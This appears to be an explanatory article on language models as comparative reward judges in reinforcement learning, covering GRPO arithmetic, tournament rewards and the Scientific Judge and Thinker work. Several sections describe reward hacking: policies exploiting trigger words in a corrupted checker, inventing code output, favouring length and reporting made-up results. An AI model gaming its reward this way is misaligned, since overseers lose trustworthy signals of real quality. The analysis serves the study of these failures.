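# Language models as comparative reward scorers in reinforcement learning, and the biases they introduce

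## How a model's verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an output. An outside evaluator gives the output a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the evaluator can be an ordinary program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. Many other tasks, such as creative writing, health advice and proposing research ideas, have no answer key, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to evaluate the policy's outputs. The judge may grade each output alone or compare several with one another. In both cases its verdict becomes the reward, so its mistakes also affect what the policy learns.

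### Why a research idea has no answer key

A research idea here is a short proposal that gives a problem, a method and usually a plan for testing it. Its worth depends on the results when someone carries it out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) makes this point about AI research, where many promising-looking ideas turn out not to work and researchers find out which of two ideas works better by implementing both. That can take weeks of a researcher's time and a good deal of computing. Reinforcement learning needs many such verdicts. A modest run of 1,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and four ideas per prompt, produces 64,000 ideas.

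Citations take years to accumulate, and an idea that a model has just written has no paper to cite. Expert opinion is faster but less reliable than one would like. Judging an idea without executing it is subjective even for experts, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, and an idea that looked novel on paper may not look novel after the experiment. The supply of ideas also keeps growing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes the new bottleneck as filtering hundreds of machine-written ideas without running every experiment. A model judge's verdict is used in place of the results of experiments that will not be run.

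### From human labels to a prompted judge

The practice grew out of work on human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people chose the better of two short segments of an agent's behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. Such a network is called a reward model, and it can score any new behaviour after training on a limited number of human comparisons.

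Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, collected rankings of model outputs, fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the policy against it. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Labelling was the expensive part, since the reward model's dataset covered some 33,000 prompts.

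Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's, but kept human labels for helpfulness. The model was shown two responses to a harmful request and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which better fitted a given principle from a list of about ten. The Anthropic team then trained a reward model on these answers, so at this stage the model's verdicts still reached the policy indirectly.

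The weakness of that intermediate reward model is that it learns from an early policy's outputs, and training moves the policy's later outputs away from anything the reward model has seen. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) removed the intermediate model. At every training step, a general-purpose model was prompted to rate the policy's output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. On a summarisation task, with a judge of the same size in both cases, human evaluators preferred the policy trained this way to one trained through a distilled reward model 60% of the time. Most of the systems in the following sections also use a prompted judge inside the training loop.

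### One step of GRPO

Most of those systems also use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the reward the policy should expect on a given prompt. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each output's reward with the average for several outputs to the same prompt.

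One step goes as follows. The policy receives a prompt, say a request for an idea on making small models reason better, and writes a group of outputs. The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 per question; four are enough here. The judge gives each output a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is that output's advantage:

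advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an output gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. To limit the change, training caps how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

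The arithmetic has consequences that are easy to miss, and small examples show them best.

| Judge's scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 2, 2, 9, 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7.75 | 0.43 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8, the policy learns to write more like the last two ideas and less like the first two, but it doesn't learn which of the two 8s is better. The second row gives the same advantages as the first, so a one-point gap affects training as much as a seven-point gap. If the four ideas in the third row are really equal and the judge marked one down by chance, that error produces the largest advantage in the table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the division for this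 kind of reason, though this gives less weight to hard questions where only a few attempts succeed.

In the last row, all four ideas get the same score. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to prevent it, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage comes out as zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that such groups are common even when the checker makes no errors, and that one variant of GRPO filters them out. With a judge of research ideas, the waste may be worse than it looks, because scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 can mean four equally good ideas or four unequal ones that the judge failed to tell apart, and the algorithm treats both cases alike.

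### Scoring alone, in pairs or in groups

A judge can give its verdict in three ways. In pointwise scoring, it scores one output on its own, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. In groupwise ranking, it takes several outputs at once and orders them or scores them against each other. Pairwise and groupwise verdicts must become numbers before GRPO can use them, and the simplest is an output's share of wins. A comparative reward is a number that depends on an output's results against other outputs.

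One argument for comparing outputs is that it needs no absolute scale. A pointwise judge has to apply some standard for a 7-out-of-10 research idea, whether the proposal is about protein folding or chatbots, but nobody has defined one. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, where they trained tool-using agents to behave safely. Their pairwise judge only had to decide which of two attempts was better. When they replaced it with a pointwise judge that labelled each attempt appropriate or inappropriate, the trained agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs 44% of the time, compared with 33% under the pairwise judge. Several of the other differences, though, were no larger than the spread between repeated runs of the same method.

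An absolute standard can also shift from one call to the next. Ranking a whole group in one call keeps the standard consistent within that group. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested this on multimodal reasoning problems by computing rewards for the same outputs repeatedly. The average variance of the reward was 0.026 with pointwise scoring and 0.016 with groupwise ranking.

The other argument for direct comparison is that it produces fewer ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gave a GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, because it used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. When it saw both answers together and could still declare a tie, it did so for 3.9% of the pairs. In about seven out of eight of the pairs that tied under separate scoring,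 the reference labels favoured one answer. On those pairs, the direct comparison picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar result. The stronger of two judges ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because its scores bunched at 0 and 9. Half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% of those derived from its rankings.

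Reducing ties helps only if the extra decisions are better than guesses. In Landesberg's data, the pairwise judge's accuracy fell to 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality, and four ideas from one policy on one prompt will often be close. If they are truly equal, all four should get the same score, and a forced ranking would reward differences that don't exist. Comparison can also introduce errors that separate scoring cannot, such as position bias, a tendency to prefer an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Comparing every pair also costs more, since it takes six calls for a group of four and 28 for a group of eight. The case for comparing seems good on balance, but the evidence comes mostly from chatbot answers and from choosing between finished outputs, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a policy trains on the choices.

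### Bias, noise and reward hacking

Any of these formats can produce a wrong verdict, and the kind of error matters a great deal. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the reward that depends on features of the output other than its quality, such as its length, its self-praise or its resemblance to the judge's own writing, and noise is the part that varies at random. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias in the policy's outputs while average true quality stalls or falls. The reward may rise the whole time. In ordinary training, experimenters see only the reward, which is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. To detect the divergence, they need a gold judge, a stronger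 or more trusted evaluator that they keep out of training and whose scores they treat as a substitute for true quality.

A bias that is harmless in an evaluation can still ruin a training run. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to any idea that calls itself a unified framework, and its random error has a standard deviation of one point. In a single evaluation, the bonus is small relative to the random error and changes the result only when two ideas would otherwise score nearly the same. Over many judgements, independent random errors partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of judgements, while the total bonus grows in proportion to that number. After 100 judgements, the bonus adds up to 20 points and the typical random total is 10, and after 10,000 judgements these figures are 2,000 and 100.

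The sum also leaves out how the policy changes in response to the reward. An evaluation measures outputs that are already written, but in training each update makes the favoured phrase a little more common. More groups then contain both an idea with the phrase and one without it, and each such group reinforces the phrase again. This effect fades only when nearly every idea contains the phrase and the policy has already learned the habit, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any bonus that all outputs share. For the same reason, a judge that scores every output one point too high does not distort training.

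In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors by deliberately corrupting an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. For consistent errors, they made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word, kept mostly correct reasoning and stopped improving too early. With "python", it learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with the clean checker. The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, since a run could collapse even when the trigger word was rare at first.

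Random errors in the rewards can also harm training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark although the experimenters had inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions; with clean rewards it reached 75.9%. Inverting that many rewards shrinks the average signal to a fifth of its size but keeps its direction. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were inverted, and when the training budget is fixed, slower learning produces a worse model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives a further reason to expect random errors to do less harm than systematic ones. It draws on older work on mislabelled data, which showed that neural networks can memorise random labels but learn patterns first.

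The mechanism does not depend on the task, although these are arithmetic and mathematics problems and a judge's taste in research proposals is subtler than a magic word. Research ideas are harder in one respect, because the effect of a bias depends on its strength relative to whatever true quality the judge can detect. The corrupted arithmetic checker still marked every correct answer as correct, so the signal from true quality was strong. Where experts disagree about which research idea is better, that signal may be weak, and a fairly small bias could outweigh it.

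## Training on ideas ranked against each other: Scientific Thinker

When a judge can barely tell good ideas from bad ones, its biases decide much of the ranking, so it makes sense to improve the judge before using its verdicts as rewards. An idea that a model has just written has no citations to score it by, but the preprint server arXiv holds millions of older papers that have had years to accumulate them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes using that citation record to train two models in turn. Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Scientific Thinker proposes research ideas and is rewarded according to Scientific Judge's comparisons of those ideas with one another.

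### A judge trained on citations

Raw citation counts favour old papers and crowded fields. To remove most of that advantage, Tong and colleagues paired papers only within the same arXiv subcategory and a similar publication window. They marked the more cited paper as the better one, and kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the larger count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations therefore make a valid pair, but papers with 100 and 80 do not, because the gap is only 20% of the larger count. The latest version of the dataset contains 720,341 pairs from papers published through 2024, about 83% of them from physics and 10% from computer science.

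The team defines a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future, and this definition gives a further reason to compare papers instead of scoring them. Write I_N(p) for the expected citations of paper p over its first N years. A paper that collects ten citations a year forever has an infinite total, and so does one that collects eight a year, so neither total can serve as a score. The difference between them still grows by two every year, which settles the order:

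paper a has more potential impact than paper b if I_N(a) − I_N(b) approaches a positive limit, or grows without bound, as N increases

The labels come from citation counts on a single date. A paper whose importance the field recognises late is therefore labelled as the loser in a comparison, a limitation the team acknowledges.

Scientific Judge starts as an ordinary chat model, which in the main experiments is one of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 4 or 30 billion parameters. The citation labels act as an answer key, so the team could train it with plain GRPO. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each consisting of reasoning followed by the letter A or B. An answer earns 1 if its letter matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Since only the letter counts, training reinforces good and poor arguments equally when they end in the right letter.

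### What the accuracy figure measures

The main test has 1,000 pairs from papers outside the training data. Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the judge chose the right paper both times. One pair contained a benchmark for continual learning and an overview of YOLOv11, a popular object-detection model. The 4-billion-parameter judge chose the overview, which has more citations, in one order and the benchmark in the other. If they had used only the order in which it chose the overview, its prediction would have counted as correct.

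Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first paper scores zero, and one that picks at random scores about 25%. The newest small judge, OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, has an accuracy of 77.3% according to its model card, compared with 58.1% for the Qwen3 model before training. Some of that gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better taste. In an earlier round of tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 7.0% to 72.1% with training. Its starting score was so far below 25% that it probably chose mostly by position at first, or often failed to give a usable answer.

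The test pairs are also easier than many of the training pairs, because the more cited paper must lead by at least 32 citations and by at least half of its own total, as with two papers that have 40 and 8 citations. Eight ideas that one model writes for the same prompt will probably be much closer together than that.

A judge's memory of published work could also inflate its score. When the 30-billion-parameter judge compared Open3D, a software library for 3D data, with a method for filling in sparse 3D scans, its reasoning included the claim that Open3D had over 10,000 citations on Google Scholar. Whether or not that number is right, the judge was relying on memory, and a new idea has no citation record to remember. To check the effect of memory, the team tested the judges on papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models. The small judge scored 80.4% on these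 papers, up from 68.6% before training, so memory of them does not explain the improvement.

Fame is harder to rule out as an influence on the judge. When the large judge compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on extracting structured information from text, it gave the "brand power" of the Gemini report as a reason to expect more citations. The prediction was correct, and brand power is a sensible basis for predicting citations. But an idea from the policy has no company or product behind it, so the judge has to rely on whatever else in a title and abstract tends to go with citations. Its accuracy on bare ideas may be much lower. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.6% accuracy on anonymised ideas with citation labels and 51.6% on ideas with peer-review labels, where guessing gives 50%.

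How well the judge generalizes to a new field seems to depend on its size. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, from a server that supplied none of the training data, citation training raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 45.0% to 71.2%. The 4-billion-parameter judge, which was later used to reward Scientific Thinker, improved only from 56.9% to 57.5%.

### From verdicts to a share of wins

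The policy reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea, also as a title and abstract. Tong and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3 reasoning models with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 such seed papers from January to July 2025. For each seed paper, the policy wrote eight ideas. The judge then received two of them at a time and was asked which would have more citations if both appeared on the same date.

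Scientific Judge gives only a letter, and GRPO needs a number for each idea. The team obtained one by running a round-robin tournament, in which every idea in the group meets every other. An idea's reward is its share of wins:

reward of idea i = (number of other ideas that i beats) / (G − 1)

G is the group size, so with G = 8, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. These rewards go into the usual GRPO formula.

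A round robin compares every pair of ideas, so a group of G ideas takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. With groups of eight, one pass through the 4,000 seed papers takes 112,000 comparisons, and the judge writes out its reasoning for each. The amount of computation probably explains why even the 30-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Other tournament designs need less computation because they compare each idea with only some of the others.

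The judge compares each pair once, in a single order. The reward therefore lacks the swapped second run that protects the accuracy figures, and in cases like the YOLOv11 pair the order decides which idea wins. The harm is limited because the policy samples its eight ideas independently, so an idea's place in the prompt has no connection with its content. Over many groups, position bias then behaves like random noise, which slows learning but doesn't push the policy towards any particular kind of idea. A preference for something in the text itself would not average out, and could push the policy towards ideas that have it.

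### Four ideas and a judge that likes length

Suppose a group has four ideas, A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst, and the judge gets all six comparisons right. A wins three times, B twice, C once and D never. The mean reward is 1/2 and the standard deviation is about 0.37.

Now suppose D is much longer than the others and the judge favours length. The bias isn't strong enough for D to beat A, but D now beats B and C. The other four verdicts stay the same.

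| Idea | Share of wins, accurate judge | Advantage | Share of wins, judge favours length | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2/3 | +0.45 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.45 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D (long) | 0 | −1.34 | 2/3 | +0.45 |

Because two of the six verdicts were wrong, training encourages D, which it would otherwise have discouraged most, and discourages B, the second-best idea. Each win that D didn't deserve is a loss for another idea, so the policy learns to write more like D and less like the shorter ideas that D wrongly beat. The policy's prompt asks for an abstract of moderate length, but the share-of-wins formula doesn't penalise a longer one.

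A bias does more damage when the ideas are close in quality. If B and C had been far better than D, the judge might have preferred them despite their length, and the bias would have changed nothing. But four equally good ideas could have abstracts of 150, 160, 170 and 180 words. If the judge settles every close call in favour of the longer text, the idea with the longest abstract wins all three of its comparisons and gets +1.34, the same advantage that A earned by being the best. A pointwise judge with the same slight preference might have given all four ideas a 7, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. A comparison has to produce a winner, so a preference too weak to move a score by a whole point can still determine the full ranking.

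The tournament is less affected by random mistakes than by consistent biases. In a group of eight, one accidental loss lowers an idea's score by only a seventh of a point, while a bias toward length can affect all seven of the idea's comparisons.

### A mean reward that never moves

Each comparison produces exactly one win, so comparing every pair in a group of G ideas produces G(G − 1)/2 wins. An idea's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1. The rewards therefore sum to G/2, and their average is always 1/2, whether the ideas are all brilliant, all useless or all identical.

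With share-of-wins rewards, the group's average reward is always 0.5, whether the ideas improve or get worse together. This doesn't harm the policy's training, because GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway, but it means that experimenters can't use the average reward to track learning. With pointwise scoring, a rising average may reflect either better ideas or reward hacking, but it does show that something is changing. To measure progress with share-of-wins rewards, experimenters need an opponent from outside the group, such as the policy as it was before training.

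A group of poor ideas also produces as strong an update as a group of good ones. A pointwise judge can give every bad idea the same low score, which cancels the update, but in a round robin without ties, the ideas in an even-sized group cannot all win the same number of comparisons. Eight ideas share 28 wins, an average of 3.5 each, so some must finish above the mean and others below it. If the judge ranks the eight ideas consistently, the winner gets an advantage of about +1.53, however narrowly it won. Even in the closest possible result, where four ideas win four times and four win three times, the advantages are +1 and −1.

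This may help early in training, since even a weak group has a better half that the policy can learn from. It becomes more of a problem later, if the policy has learned most of what it can from the judge and its ideas on a given paper are about equally good. The updates don't shrink then, but the judge's preferences that drive them may mostly reflect chance and style. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 for Scientific Thinker compared with 0.03 for Scientific Judge. However, the team made only one pass through the 4,000 seed papers, which limits how far the policy could drift in this way.

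### How the trained policies performed

Tong and colleagues used the original policy as the outside opponent. For each of 200 test papers from January to July 2025, the trained and original policies each proposed one idea. Three larger models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which idea would have more impact, and the majority decided. The order of the two ideas was random for each vote. A second set of 200 papers, from August to December 2025, tested whether the gains extended beyond the training period.

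The team also trained each policy with an ordinary Qwen3 model as its judge, the same model the small Scientific Judge was trained from. These runs show how much the citation training contributed. The table gives win rates over the untrained policy, where 50% would mean no change.

| Policy | Judge that supplied the reward | January–July papers | August–December papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | Scientific Judge (4 billion) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
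| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary Qwen3 (4 billion) | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Scientific Judge (4 billion) | 76.5% | 76.0% |

With 200 papers in a test, each figure could be off by five or six points in either direction by chance alone. The 8.5-point difference between the two judges on the earlier papers would not be very convincing by itself, but the 12.5-point difference on the later papers makes it hard to dismiss. Citation training seems to produce a better reward, at least by the standards of these evaluators. The ordinary judge still did surprisingly well without it. Measured from 50%, the policy it trained gained about 70% as much as the other policy on the earlier papers and about 60% as much on the later ones.

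The 30-billion-parameter policy also competed directly against the three larger models. Before training, its ideas won 37.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, 33.0% against GLM-5 and 20.5% against Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 30.3%. After training, they won 61.0%, 58.5% and 43.0% of the time, an average of 54.2%, so the policy still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. The same three models served as the jury, so each voted on its own ideas. If models favour their own writing, Scientific Thinker's 54.2% may slightly underestimate the win rate a neutral jury of language models would give it.

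These win rates had already appeared alongside the scores of an older Scientific Judge, which reached 75.3% on an earlier test set. That older judge was therefore probably used to train the policies, and the newer figure of 77.3% should not be taken as its accuracy.

### What a jury of language models cannot settle

The three evaluators took no part in training and come from different developers than the judge does, and in that sense they serve as a gold judge. Their votes make it unlikely that the policy merely found a trick that works on one small Qwen model, like the magic words in the experiments with corrupted arithmetic checkers. Such a trick would probably not have worked so often on the three larger models.

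They are much less useful as a check on tastes that language models share. In the evaluation they received the same prompt the judge had received in training, including the question about citation counts, and saw only a title and an abstract. If all four models lean towards longer abstracts or more sweeping claims, training would strengthen that tendency in the policy, and the evaluation would record the result as better ideas. The 73.0% win rate with the ordinary judge could mean that much of the gain came from learning what language models like, or that an ordinary Qwen3 model already has a reasonable sense of which ideas are good. The win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

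Tong and colleagues defend the jury by citing its record on real papers, where its majority vote picked the more cited paper 84.4% of the time. That is a good record, but the policy's ideas differ from real abstracts because they report invented results. The policy is told to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and typical abstracts report results. One of the trained policy's proposals is MetaAgent, a system for models that learn to use new tools, which according to its abstract "outperforms fixed-tool baselines" across scientific and engineering domains. Nobody has built MetaAgent or run the comparison. The untrained policy also invents results, so this habit did not begin with the training. But Scientific Judge learned from abstracts in which such claims usually had an experiment behind them, and it may well have learned to associate strong results with citations. The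 reward does nothing to discourage the policy from inventing results.

The evaluators' reasons also mix substance with presentation. In one case, the seed paper argued that reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly amplifies what a model has already learned. The untrained policy proposed mixing more varied solutions into the model's earlier training to give reinforcement learning a wider range to work with. The trained policy proposed a reward bonus for unlikely but promising lines of reasoning and named the method UG-VR. All three evaluators preferred the second idea. GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 gave the reason that researchers could adopt it more easily, which is a fair point about its likely influence. Gemini 3 Pro called it more elegant and "better-branded". A catchy name may attract citations, so this was not obviously a bad reason for a citation forecast. But someone deciding which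 experiment to run would want to know which method works better, and a citation forecast is only indirect evidence of that.

Blind comparisons by human experts, with abstracts of matched length, would show whether the preference extends beyond language models, and running the experiments would show more. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models and may not fully reflect potential impact because none of the ideas were carried out. They suggest implementing a subset. They also accept that scientific taste covers more than expected citations, and mention the feasibility of experiments and the ability to recognise distinctive and diverse ideas. The present reward is poorly suited to teaching either. Whether an experiment is practical is hard to judge from a title and abstract, and the tournament does not reward an idea for differing from the other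 seven, so a policy can keep repeating one successful formula without losing reward.

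## Other ways to turn comparisons into rewards

Scientific Thinker's round robin takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight ideas. If the judge never contradicted itself, 16 well-chosen comparisons would always be enough to sort them. Real judges make mistakes, which the extra comparisons help average out, but each comparison requires another call to the judge. Most alternatives save calls by comparing fewer pairs or showing the judge more outputs at once, which also changes how much reward each output gets. The experiments below used creative writing, web research reports, chatbot answers and mathematics questions about images, so they are only indirect evidence about research ideas.

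### One output as the reference

The simplest way to make fewer comparisons is to choose one output from the group as a reference and compare each of the other seven only with it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a creative-writing model this way in *Writing-Zero*. For each prompt, they picked the reference at random from the policy's outputs. An output got +1 if the judge scored it above the reference and −1 if not. They used these numbers directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

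An output's reward therefore depends heavily on which reference it is compared with. Suppose the judge ranks eight outputs consistently. If the third-best is the reference, two outputs get +1 and five get −1. If the sixth-best is the reference, five get +1 and two get −1. The fourth-best output gets −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. Its average reward, with each of the other seven outputs as the reference, is 4/7 − 3/7, or +1/7. In general, an output's average reward is twice its share of wins minus one. On average, a random reference thus gives the same reward as a round robin, apart from scale, with a quarter of the comparisons but much more noise.

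The worst cases occur when the reference is the best or worst output in its group. If it is the best, the other seven all get −1, and since there is no group mean to subtract, training would discourage all of them. Jia and colleagues drop a group when more than 80% of its rewards have the same sign. This also removes groups in which the judge overrates a superficial feature of the reference, but only if that feature decides nearly every comparison.

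The baseline for this method was a conventional reward model that scored each text alone and supplied rewards for GRPO. Both runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 1.23 on 211 in-house prompts before training. The scores came from a separate evaluator that agreed well with human ratings, and they rose to 3.84 with pairwise training and 2.83 with pointwise training. The pointwise-trained policy had begun to produce largely unreadable text, and its explanations of how well it had met the request were seven times as long. It still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark, with 8.87 against 8.29.

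Surprisingly, the pointwise reward model was more accurate on existing texts, agreeing with 64.7% of one set of human preferences, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Accuracy on those texts was evidently a poor guide to how well each model would work as a reward. However, the pairwise judge also wrote a critique before scoring, and its policy was trained with a different algorithm, so that policy's advantage can't be attributed to the pairwise format alone. The human evaluation, which used policies trained from a stronger starting model, was also less decisive. The pairwise-trained policy won on 28 prompts, lost on 18 and tied on 120, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

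### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament compares the better outputs more often. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *Tournament-GRPO* to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. They shuffled eight reports into four pairs, and the judge picked a winner from each. Every winner got a point and went on to the next round. One tournament takes seven calls to the judge and gives the champion three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each and the other four reports none. They repeated the tournament with new pairings, added up each report's points and rescaled the totals so that the highest in the group became 1 and the lowest became 0.

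The tournament is repeated because a report's score depends partly on which opponents it draws. Even with an accurate judge, the second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, and then it scores no more than the worst. The chance of this happening in three tournaments out of three is one in 343. The team also tried contests between four reports, with two advancing from each, until two were left. This takes only three calls per tournament, but the judge has to read four reports in each call.

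Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reduced the luck by seeding the draw. They had the policy write one output by always taking the most likely next token, and compared each of the others with it. They then arranged the knockout so that the strongest outputs would meet late. Eight outputs need seven comparisons for the seeding and seven for the knockout, or 28 calls to the judge because each comparison is made in both orders. They found the rankings nearly as accurate as those from comparing every pair.

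In Yang and colleagues' experiment, after the first pass through the training data, five pointwise methods averaged 38.98 on a benchmark of research reports, a full round robin scored 46.25, and three repeats of the knockout scored 52.28. After the second pass, the best tournament setting scored 55.09, the best pointwise method 50.71, and the round robin 50.57.

The tournament's lead is less secure than these figures suggest. More repeats should make the reward less noisy, but going from three to four lowered the first-pass score from 52.28 to 46.33, and the three-repeat run fell to 47.81 after the second pass. The team tried ten tournament settings but only one round robin, so picking the best setting favours the tournament. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was both the training judge and the benchmark evaluator, so a higher score could partly mean that the policy had learned that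 model's preferences more thoroughly.

### Earlier outputs as a measuring scale

Knockouts and round robins discard every output after it is judged. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that keeps some outputs as a scale for judging later groups. Each prompt has its own buffer, which starts with four answers ordered from worst to best. When the policy writes eight new answers, the judge compares each one separately with the buffer and places it below the worst answer, above the best or between two neighbours. If several new answers land in the same place, one more call ranks them against each other.

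The result is a complete order, which the method converts into evenly spaced rewards:

reward = −1 + 2 × (number of outputs ranked below) / (G − 1)

With G = 8, the worst answer gets −1, the best gets +1, and each step up in rank adds 2/7. New answers that beat everything in the buffer can join it, so the scale extends upwards as the policy improves.

The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and 1,000 chatbot prompts. The average score on four benchmarks was 57.27, compared with 53.06 for GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge. Without the second step, which separates answers in the same gap, the score fell to 54.34. Comparing each answer with seven fixed references gave 51.61, worse than pointwise scoring. Jia and colleagues had rejected older references for a related reason, that an improving policy soon surpasses them. But the evidence for updating the buffer is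 mixed. Freezing it after the first pass lowered the score by 2.3 points when the initial answers came from an existing dataset, but raised it by 1.2 points when they came from the policy. As with the research reports, the training judge also graded the benchmarks.

A buffer of earlier outputs is useful only when the same prompt comes up again. Scientific Thinker was given each seed paper only once, so a buffer would have held no earlier ideas to reuse.

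### A policy that judges its own outputs

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the policy as its own judge. The policy, another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote four answers to each prompt and compared every pair twice in each order. This took 24 calls per prompt, and groups of eight would need 112. Each answer's reward came from its share of wins, following the Copeland method from voting theory. To control length, the team counted only comparisons between answers within about 20% of each other's length and gave shorter winners more credit. Summaries stayed near 600 tokens with this length control but quickly grew to over 1,000 without it.

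The same model also trained as a judge. A verdict earned +1 for agreeing with the ranking produced by all the verdicts together and −1 for contradicting it. This can discourage careless verdicts, but it adds no outside information about which answer is better. If the model prefers confident-sounding answers in every comparison, those verdicts agree with the overall ranking, and training reinforces the preference.

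The policy still improved on an outside chatbot benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where its length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the judge training, it reached only 54.50%. Self-Rewarding, an earlier method in which the model scores its own answers one at a time, ended at 51.29%, slightly below the starting model. Self-Rewarding uses a different training algorithm, however, so the 8.6-point gap overstates the benefit of comparing answers. Another baseline, which used the policy's own pairwise judgments without this reward scheme, reached 54.07%.

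### Ranking the whole group in one call

A judge can also read all eight outputs and rank them in a single call. *Prioritizing the Best* applied this to mathematics and other reasoning problems with images. A program first set aside the outputs with wrong answers, and the judge then sorted the rest into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. Each output got one point for every output in a lower tier and half a point for every output tied with it, and this total was divided by the number of other outputs in the ranking. If A is alone at the top, B and C tie, and D comes last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

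After training with these rewards, the policy gave a correct answer that matched its own reasoning 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% with a pointwise judge and 47.4% with a reward for correct answers alone.

The benefit was smaller for chatbot answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with several kinds of reward and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The policy scored 48.4 with pointwise rewards, 49.4 with rankings of the whole group, and 51.6 when the reward was each answer's share of wins across all pairs. The uncertainty on each score was about one point, so ranking the whole group was not clearly better than scoring each answer alone.

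### What the methods cost

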